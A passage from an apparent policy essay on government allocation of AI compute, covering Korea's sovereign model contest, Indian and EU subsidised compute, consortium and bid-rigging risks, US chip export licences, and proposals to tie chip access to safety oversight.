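The ministry still plans to choose the two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. But the contest may not reach its original goal, because strong rivalry among a few domestic companies does not guarantee a strong result by international standards. In early December, ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reported that the main Korean models scored 8 to 14 on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 66 for the leader.

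### Subsidised and public compute elsewhere

India set the price of compute separately from choosing which developers would receive it. The government asked data-centre companies for price bids on each type of chip, then invited the other qualified companies to match the lowest bid. In January 2025 it announced ten providers with about 18,700 GPUs. The government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users, who were to pay less than 100 rupees (a little over $1) an hour. Letting rivals match the lowest price weakens the incentive to bid low, because a company that bids high can still take part, but the first prices were low by international standards.

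A panel then chose which developers would build national models. The first deadline, in February 2025, brought 67 proposals, and the Indian government chose Sarvam AI in April. By September it had selected 12 developers from about 500 proposals. Because it took proposals in monthly batches, later applicants could see who had won and roughly what the winners had promised. But with hundreds of applicants, none could rely on the others to compete less hard.

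The European Union selects both the sites for public AI computing and the users who get time on them. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with support for AI companies, which then give computing time to applicants. In an earlier EU competition, 94 companies applied and four won, sharing 8 million GPU hours. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Its 2025 call for informal proposals drew 76 responses.

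Public compute programmes in Britain and the United States mainly support researchers. In January 2025 an official British plan recommended that programme directors "with significant autonomy" allocate some public compute, and the government accepted the recommendation. One person's judgement could then decide an award, which would come close to a beauty contest. The US pilot of a national AI research resource, which began in 2024, gave priority in its first call to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This criterion favoured proposals to study safety, but did not test whether applicants developed their own models safely.

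In most of these schemes, applicants send confidential proposals to reviewers, and there are far more applicants than in Korea, so tacit collusion is less likely. The exception is the gigafactories, because few companies can finance one and those companies often apply together.

### When rivals apply together

A consortium can bring together skills that no single applicant has. Motif's bid for the extra Korean place had 29 participating institutions, including Seoul National University, KAIST and an accounting firm, according to ZDNet Korea's *[독자 AI 재도전] '4파전' 복원이냐 '3파전' 축소냐…결과에 업계 촉각*. But KAIST had itself entered the original contest. Its support strengthened Motif's bid and removed a possible rival, although KAIST might not have tried again on its own.

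Large consortia also discourage small companies from bidding. In *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026), a start-up official said that forming and running a consortium was a heavy burden. If officials give points for the number of partners, they may get fewer bids, with more partners in each.

In Germany, Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group, Ionos, SAP and Siemens discussed a joint gigafactory bid in 2025. The talks failed, and several of the companies submitted separate proposals. The government and the EU could therefore compare German plans that would have been combined if the talks had succeeded. A reasonable test for a joint bid is whether each partner could have made a credible bid alone, and the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach. If they could, officials should ask what the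 joint bid adds.

Korea may soon face this question on a larger scale. Its frontier programme would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money and provide more than 10,000 GPUs. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reported in October that the government first considered giving the work to the two finalists, then decided on a separate call to avoid favouring them. Officials have not decided whether one lead company would work with several partners. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* quotes a vice minister as saying that companies and experts agreed Korea should concentrate its resources. That may be right, because splitting the chips among several teams could leave each with too few. But if the leading developers form one company, the government, like the US telephone regulator after a full settlement, will have nobody to compare it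 with.

In another Korean programme, "AI for Everyone", consortia under SK Telecom, Kakao and KT run a public service in which at least 30% of model use must come from other Korean companies' models, according to ITHome. The rule spreads demand among developers, but it also makes each consortium depend on suppliers it may compete against in the next contest.

Rules that require more than one bidder can also produce sham bids, as they seem to have done in the Russian lease auctions. In November the Korean competition authority fined nine companies for rigging 95 public tenders for chip-design software between 2005 and 2025. 김 (2026), in *한 가족 회사 3곳, 반도체 설계SW 입찰서 20년간 '들러리 담합'*, reported that the companies won 91 of those tenders. A tender with only one bidder would have failed and might have led to a lower negotiated price, so the companies arranged for others to submit losing bids. One family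 controlled three of the companies, and staff in a single office prepared the bids for all three. The case is unrelated to the AI contest, but it shows why officials should check who owns each applicant before treating two applications as competition.

### Chip export licences

Governments can also control compute by deciding who may buy chips. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department widened its licence requirements for advanced chips, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Officials review these applications case by case.

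The limit is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also reflects the length of the numbers it processes. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The 1,000 B200s that each Korean team receives would be about three times the limit.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain licences.

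Case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion, but the licences do not meet the main condition for tacit collusion, because approving one application does not leave fewer licences for others. US law also generally keeps licence applications confidential, so an exporter cannot see what its rival has offered. There is no public sign that applicants have coordinated. However, as in the US review of frontier models, once one applicant makes a concession, officials could come to expect it from everyone.

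The November rule cancelled a January 2025 rule that would have made applicants compete more directly for licences. The earlier rule capped the total computing power that most countries could import, so licensing a large shipment to one buyer could have left less for others in the same country. The new rule has no such cap, but a shortage of licensing staff could still make early approval scarce, especially as the 90-day deadline approaches.

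These licences are meant to control who uses the chips. They do not test whether the buyer develops AI safely.

### Chips in return for safety oversight

Some proposals would add that test. Under the one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which would reserve the latest chips for developers that accept government oversight, the oversight would become stricter in stages:

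- Before training, the developer would give the regulator a risk assessment, and might later need approval to start.
- It would protect the model against theft to a set security standard.
- Auditors would receive reports on how large data centres use their chips, to detect secret training runs.
- Before release, independent evaluators would test the model, and the regulator might decide whether the developer could release it.

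An international agreement would extend the condition to governments. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips, so it could not attract developers by offering weaker rules. The plan relies on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. If developers could train equally capable models with far fewer chips, withholding them would be much less effective.

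If there are enough chips, this is a threshold approval, so developers have no limited places to collude over. But the proposal notes that the most advanced chips are in short supply. Suppose three developers meet the safety condition and each wants 50,000 chips, but only 100,000 are available. If officials allocate the chips by comparing safety plans, they create a beauty contest among three companies that know each other well and may be able to agree to offer weaker plans. The government could avoid this by publishing the safety requirement as a pass mark and selling the chips by sealed bid to developers that meet it. That would favour the richest developers, so the government might also reserve some chips for newcomers.

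A government could instead set conditions on how developers use their chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Such a share is easy to state and compare, but harder to check. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. A developer could meet the requirement by labelling research it would have done anyway as safety research.

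Gan's model gives some support to fixing the share in advance. In its calibrated scenario, committing to a constant rule before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside if the research does not also speed up capabilities. The result depends on assumed risks, and the model has one developer with no rivals. But it suggests that officials would lose little by publishing a fixed share, which would also spare developers from guessing how much safety research will win them chips.
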